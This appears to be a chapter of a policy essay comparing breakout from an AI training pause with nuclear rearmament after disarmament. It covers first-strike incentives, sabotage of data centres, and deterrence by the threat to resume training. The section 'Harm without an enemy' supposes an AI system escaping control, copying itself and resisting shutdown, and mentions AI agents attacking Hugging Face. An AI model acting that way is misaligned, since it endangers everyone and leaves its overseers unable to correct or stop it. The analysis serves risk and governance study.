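A violator that had gathered more chips than its rivals might have the world's best AI model to itself for some months. The danger to the others would depend on what it could do with the model before they caught up. Strategists have asked since the 1940s what a government could do with a similar lead in nuclear weapons. The pessimists among them think that in a disarmed world the first government to rebuild a bomb could use it as soon as it was ready, and would feel pressure to do so.

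### The urge to strike first

In his 1962 article *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, Schelling wrote that "short of universal brain surgery", people would always remember how to make weapons. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who quotes the line in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, expected a "mad scramble to rearm" once any state thought its existence was at stake.

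Schelling's 2009 essay describes what the winner of that scramble might do. It could attack the enemy's laboratories and bomb material while it built more weapons, and demand surrender. It could threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy let inspectors or saboteurs search the country. Or it could try to kill the enemy's leaders all at once. Schelling ironically calls all of this self-defence. Governments could foresee these moves, so they would keep lists of targets and rehearse their own plans, and every crisis would become a nuclear crisis.

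Kahn had reached a similar view by 1960. In a passage that Ford quotes, he imagined a disarmament agreement breaking down and one side taking the lead. That side might think it was doing "a great public service" by ending the arms race before a balance of terror returned, and the surest way to end it would be to destroy the opponent. Kahn also thought each country would have to presume that the others had hidden a few weapons. Ten hidden warheads hardly matter between countries with thousands, but they might decide a war against a country with none. He therefore preferred arsenals large enough that some cheating would make little difference.

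Ford compares the danger to the outbreak of war in 1914. Germany planned to win its main battles before Russia finished its slow mobilisation. Once Russia began to mobilise, Germany could not wait without putting that plan at risk, so the timetable could lead to war even if nobody particularly wanted one.

### Whether factories can deter factories

The opposite hope, that the ability to build bombs could itself keep the peace, appeared as early as 1946 in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the first serious American plan for controlling atomic energy. The report proposed giving the dangerous plants to an international authority. Such an authority could never defend a plant against the country it stood in, so the report also proposed spreading the plants among the major countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others could seize theirs, and nobody would gain.

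Schell revived the idea in *The Abolition*, where "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Nations would keep the agreement without a world police force because each would know that a breakdown "would be to no one's advantage". A critic in The New York Review of Books quoted that last phrase and complained that Schell never explained how the powers would preserve their stalemate. Kahn had doubts about complete disarmament, but he agreed with Schell in part. He thought that a country able to expand its forces quickly could keep others from gaining by breaking an arms control treaty.

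Waltz replied that only weapons that have already been built deter anyone. An aggressor might seize a city such as Hamburg before its victim had rearmed. Once rearmed, the victim would have to risk nuclear war to get one city back, and it might well decide not to. Waltz also thought allies would not trust a protector that had only the factories to build weapons, since many had doubted American promises even when the United States had thousands of warheads.

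His objection is strong when the violator wants something it can take in a few weeks, but weaker when the violator has to live with the result. A government that expects its rivals to have bombs by next year may see little point in a few months' advantage, unless it can use those months to stop them from ever catching up. The length of that advantage and the safety of the slower side's factories therefore matter a great deal.

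The strategist Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on this kind of deterrence, thought unequal rebuilding speeds might be its most serious problem. Suppose one country needs 60 days to rebuild a weapon and its rival needs 90. If both start on the same day, the first has a monopoly for 30 days. If it also hides its first 30 days of work, the monopoly lasts 60 days. Mazarr worried that dictatorships might be faster, because legislatures and pressure groups can delay a democracy. He still doubted that a race would end in war, because he thought governments were very unlikely to plan to fire weapons as soon as they had assembled them. Ford finds this too trusting unless the loser's means of rebuilding could survive an attack.

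The steps of rearmament might be hard to protect. An attacker can disable a missile on a submarine at sea only by destroying the missile or the submarine. A country that has to reassemble the warhead, recommission the missile, fit the two together, load the submarine and get it out of port can fail at any of these steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance of surviving an attack. The chance that all five survive is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If the country had a second, separate site for every step, each step would have a 96 per cent chance of surviving, and the chance that all five survive would rise to about 82 per cent.

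The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz think that deep tunnels could make a successful attack much less likely. Ford replies that the parts would have to work together after an attack, which is harder than keeping each intact in its own cave. Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, asks under what conditions states would have little reason to rearm merely because an adversary might. Spare capacity that an enemy can't destroy seems to be one such condition, though it would be expensive and would make a disarmed country look ready for nuclear war.

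### Answers to Schelling

Alex Bollfrass, then working on disarmament at the Stimson Center, thought Schelling had overrated the bomb. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) borrows the writer Ward Wilson's argument that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the South gave up only when its armies were surrounded. A handful of nuclear weapons is not much use against armies. Bollfrass also expects a disarmed world to have a strong enforcement system that would respond quickly to a violation with conventional forces.

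The point about cities doesn't fully answer Schelling's argument, because his first striker aims at a few laboratories and stores of plutonium, and a handful of bombs might well be enough to destroy those. Conventional enforcement is also much easier to imagine against a small state. Ford cites RAND analysts who could picture a prompt attack on a new arsenal in a country like North Korea but found it very hard to picture one on Russia or China.

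Bollfrass is more persuasive about politics. He expects the great powers to give up their weapons only after settling their worst disputes, so they would fear one another less than Schelling assumes. Schelling in effect takes the weapons out of today's world and leaves the rest as it is. Other details of his scenario would change too. A government would post guards over its plutonium rather than leave it in a freezer where a thief could find it. It would also keep a team of experts in practice, and inspectors could look for both the guards and the experts. Still, countries that disarmed as friends may be enemies fifty years later, and Schelling was mainly worried about what would happen if a major war came anyway.

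This reassurance applies poorly to AI. Rival governments might agree to a pause because they all feared the same systems. They could sign it within a few years, under the pressure of an accident, without settling any of their disputes. An AI pause might therefore start with the level of mistrust that Bollfrass thinks a disarmed world would have overcome.

Schelling asked whether a government would lose a war without resorting to nuclear weapons. In the same essay, he counts about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and nobody used them. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. The United States also did not use its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 to attack the Soviet programme that was about to end it. Governments can therefore resist the urge to strike first. But neither Vietnam nor Afghanistan threatened the survival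 of the nuclear power, and neither opponent was weeks away from a bomb of its own. Governments would find it much harder to hold back in a race to rearm during a great war.

### What the first advanced model is worth

A nuclear bomb is useful as a threat the day it is finished. The first advanced AI model after a pause would give its developer some advantages immediately and others much later. Someone who wanted military power from it would usually have to design weapons with its help, test them, build factories and train soldiers.

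By the estimate in the previous section, a developer with ten times as many chips as its rivals is more than eight months ahead. Suppose the lead is exactly eight months, and each developer needs another twelve to turn its model into a new weapon. The leader has the weapon twelve months after finishing its model and its rivals have it after twenty, so the slow conversion does not by itself shorten the leader's eight-month monopoly. But the rivals have a year's warning, and for the last four months of that year they have an equally good model. They can use the time to build defences, steal the design or interfere with the factory. If they learn from the leader which approach works and need only six months for the conversion, they have the weapon after fourteen months, and the leader's monopoly lasts two.

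The gap could also widen, because a leader whose AI did most of its research might advance faster than its rivals. If each advance sped up the next enough to keep progress accelerating, a lead of a few months might be worth far more in AI than in nuclear weapons. The rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues does not yet show feedback that strong.

A model that was very good at breaking into computers could attack rivals' power grids, steal their models or spoil their training runs within days, without anyone having to build a factory first. This is the closest AI comes to Schelling's first striker, who uses a brief lead to destroy the other side's chance of catching up. The decision to attack might also be easier because the attacker could act without killing anyone or admitting what it had done.

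*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by a blogger named pimpale, considers whether a lead in AI could neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent. It looks at a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of a country's nuclear weapons are in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons whose positions are known. The attacker would have to find the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the other side could respond. Missiles fired from near the coast, or weapons in orbit, might arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a counterattack.

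This is one person's reasoning, and it is mostly about how hard the task would be. Even if a model produced a method for tracking submarines, its owner would have to build the sensors, put them in the sea and trust them completely, because one missed submarine can destroy many cities. An attacker might also have to disarm several allied countries at once.

An AI pause would take place in a world that still had thousands of nuclear weapons. After nuclear disarmament, the first state to rearm would face rivals with no bombs. A developer that broke an AI pause would face governments that could threaten its country with destruction however good its model was. That makes coercion by the leader much less likely to succeed. It also gives nuclear powers a reason to act early if they believe the leader's next model will find their submarines.

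### Harm without an enemy

Everything so far assumes that the owner of a bomb or a model controls it and means to use it against someone. An AI system could also do harm its developer didn't intend, because it pursued the wrong aims and the developer failed to notice or couldn't stop it. A jump makes this more likely if the new system is stronger than anything people have tested. Lifting a pause as planned could then end in disaster even if nobody cheated or threatened anyone.

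Nuclear rearmament can cause accidents too. Ford cites Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who expected more mistakes from forces that had not recently practised fitting warheads to missiles. In 2007 an American bomber carried nuclear-armed cruise missiles around the United States for several hours without anyone realising that the warheads were real. An Air Force investigation traced the error to years of declining attention to nuclear work. Forces that had been idle for decades and were rearming in a hurry would presumably do worse.

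Still, a warhead that goes off by mistake destroys one place and can't go on to attack another. The explosion might lead to a war, but only if people decided to start one. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could copy itself and might resist attempts to shut it down. The people who trained it would be in as much danger as anyone else. OpenAI's agents caused harm on a small scale, without an enemy being involved, when they attacked Hugging Face, though that incident had nothing to do with a pause.

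A model gives its owner an advantage over rivals only if it is both powerful and obedient. A powerful model that doesn't obey endangers its owner. People who expect alignment to be easy should therefore worry mostly about who builds a powerful model first, while people who expect it to be hard should worry about how many developers try to build one and how carefully they do it.

Lifting a pause as planned can therefore be about as dangerous as a single developer breaking it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a violator working secretly and in a hurry has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system. If the pause is instead lifted as planned, ten developers start again with inspectors watching and time to run tests, and each has a 1 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them loses control is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, which is almost the same as the violator's.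 The risk would be higher if the ten began to race and became careless, and lower if they shared what they learnt from the first test that went wrong.

### Would rivals attack an AI project?

The best-known proposal for applying nuclear deterrence to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It argues that no great power would let a rival seek sole control of superintelligence without trying to stop it. The threatened power would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Because each side could do this to the other, neither would try for sole control. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

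The name makes the two situations sound more alike than they are. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after its enemy attacks, whereas a country that sabotages an AI project acts first, against a rival that may say it is only doing research. This also differs from Schelling's race, in which the side that has finished its bomb attacks the side that has not. Here the side that is behind attacks the leader, and it has to do so before the leader finishes, because afterwards the model could be copied to other sites or used in its own defence.

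An attacker therefore has to know how far its rival has got. Jason Ross Arnold centres his criticism on this requirement in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and buildings more easily than they can detect a better training method, so a government might miss the decisive project or attack a harmless one.

A pause would help with this problem by setting a clear limit, which doesn't exist now. Any training run above the limit would be a violation, and nobody would have to guess whether it was a bid for supremacy. The pause would help much less once it ended. If governments lifted the limit on a fixed date, a country that was behind could expect its rival to pull further ahead legally, and it would have the same motive for sabotage but no violation to cite.

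An open attack on data centres in the United States or China would risk a war that could kill far more people than most governments would expect an AI system to kill. States do sometimes use force against a capability they fear, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is much more plausible than an open attack. It would probably delay a project rather than end it, and several governments might be sabotaging each other's projects at once.

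Sabotage could make a jump more dangerous. Engineers who expect interference have a reason to finish quickly and to keep their work secret from outsiders, including safety researchers. If a system behaved strangely, they might blame a foreign attack and miss their own mistake. But a government that knew its rivals were watching might decide a secret training run was not worth the trouble.

### The inspectors' list of targets

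Mazarr pointed out that a disarmed country would have to show inspectors the places from which it could rearm, which would also show its enemies where to strike. He described this as a direct trade-off between verification and survivability, and was not sure anyone could resolve it. Schelling raised the same objection to proposals to store warheads under inspection. Keeping them in a few known places would undo decades of effort to spread American forces out so that no single attack could destroy many of them.

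An AI pause that required governments to declare their data centres, as MIRI's draft treaty does, would create a similar list. The biggest sites would lose little secrecy, since a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide from a satellite. The smallest would be too unimportant to bomb. An attacker would learn most about the mid-sized sites, which intelligence services might otherwise miss.

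Nuclear rearmament and AI pauses differ in whether the capacity to restart should survive an attack. Schell's scheme works only if the means of rearming can survive one, so an exposed factory weakens it. An AI pause doesn't have to rely on anyone being able to resume training, and MIRI's researchers see the vulnerability that worried Mazarr as useful because they want other countries to be able to disable a violator's chips.

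It is also useful to a violator. A country with a secret data centre could begin its forbidden training run and attack its rivals' declared sites at the same time, leaving them unable to catch up. Most of the world's AI chips belong to a handful of companies, so it might not need to hit many places, and it could aim at the power lines and cooling instead of the buildings. Drell and Jeanloz's answer of digging deep tunnels is much less practical for data centres, which need huge amounts of electricity and have to get rid of the heat.

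Data centres would keep running hospital software and payment systems during a pause, so an attack would hurt people who had nothing to do with AI research. That might discourage some attackers. Governments could reduce the risk of attack by letting an international body hold the exact locations of the middle-sized sites, but its records would then be worth stealing.

### Deterring a cheat by threatening to resume

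The AI version of Schell's argument is that nobody will break a pause if everyone else can quickly start training again. A violator would face the consequences of cheating and then lose its lead. Companies could cheaply maintain the ability to resume, because they would keep their chips and engineers busy with existing models.

For the threat to work, rivals would need roughly equal capacity, which is why the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed spreading the plants among countries. But Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, that advantage equals about seven months of ordinary progress, if each country could use its whole share. A Chinese threat to resume would therefore do little to deter an American breach, while the American threat to China would be strong. China might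 refuse to join such a pause, or ask the United States to give up chips first.

A second difficulty is motive. Ford notes that the threat to rebuild deters a state only if it wants nuclear weapons because of other states' nuclear arsenals. A state that fears a neighbour's tanks might accept a return to nuclear rivalry in order to have its own bomb. Similarly, a government that broke an AI pause to beat its rivals would be disappointed if they caught up, but one that wanted a new medicine or help for a failing economy would get it whether or not its rivals resumed development.

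The main difference is what happens when someone carries out the threat to respond in kind. If Russia rebuilt ten warheads and the United States answered with ten of its own, the American warheads would at least cancel some of Russia's advantage. If a second developer answered an illegal training run with its own, it would cancel the first developer's commercial or military lead, but if the systems were unsafe, the second run would produce another unsafe system.

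Suppose each hurried training run has a 5 per cent chance of producing a system that escapes control. Without any threat to resume, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone breaks the pause, and only the violator trains. The overall chance of disaster is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. Now suppose four other developers have promised to resume if anyone cheats. A violation then leads to five runs, and the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The promise reduces the danger only if it cuts the chance of a violation from 20 per cent to less than about 4.4 per cent.

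These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the runs as independent. If all five used the same methods, they might all fail or all succeed, and the extra four would add less risk. The calculation also ignores what the violator might do deliberately with a system it did control, which is the harm that resuming is meant to prevent. But it shows that a threat that would stabilise nuclear disarmament could make an AI pause more dangerous, even while preventing most of the cheating.

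The promise might not be believable anyway. Ford reports a similar doubt about nuclear weapons, that an American president might hesitate to restart production if doing so would set off a wave of bomb-building around the world. The weapons inspector David Kay added that governments sometimes avoid finding a violation because they dread having to respond. Both problems would be worse for AI. A government that joined a pause because it thought the systems might kill everyone would be threatening to build such a system itself, and a violator could reasonably doubt that it would.

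Rivals could make a more limited threat by promising to use their permitted models and idle chips for defence, for instance to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. This would reduce what a violator could gain without adding another untested system. Schell hoped for something similar from missile defence in a disarmed world, where large, tested defences would stop the small, untested force that a cheat could build. Defences against AI would be least effective against a system its own developer had lost control of, because it might attack in ways nobody had planned for.

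### Who would be in danger

Nuclear breakout mainly endangers the violator's rivals, at least until they rearm. An AI jump could endanger the violator's rivals if the developer controls its system, or everyone if it doesn't. The table lists the likely victims for each way a halt could end.

| How the halt ends | Nuclear rearmament | Jump in AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Secret violation | Rivals, as soon as the violator has a usable weapon | Rivals if the violator controls its system, everyone if it does not |
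| Open withdrawal | Rivals, though they have warning and can rearm | The same as for a secret violation, plus people near data centres that rivals might attack |
| Collapse in a crisis | All the countries that race to rearm, and their neighbours | Everyone, because many developers hurry at once |
| Planned lifting | Few proposals include it | Everyone, though nobody need intend any harm |

In most of these cases, an AI jump is milder than nuclear breakout for the first few weeks. The developer has no bomb to threaten a city with, and it usually has to do a lot of work in the open before its model changes the balance of power. Its rivals would still have their nuclear weapons and armies. Unlike a neighbour's new warhead, which benefits nobody else, the new system might even benefit other countries if it were safe and its owner sold access to it.

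The worst outcome of a jump in AI could endanger more people than a jump in nuclear rearmament, though, and bargaining may not limit the harm. A government threatened with a bomb can give in, and most of its people will live, but an AI system with the wrong aims may have no demands that anyone can meet. Nuclear rearmament could also kill hundreds of millions of people if the race ended in a large war, but a state that had just begun to rebuild would not have enough weapons for that. An AI system would need no such build-up if it could copy itself onto chips already installed during the pause.
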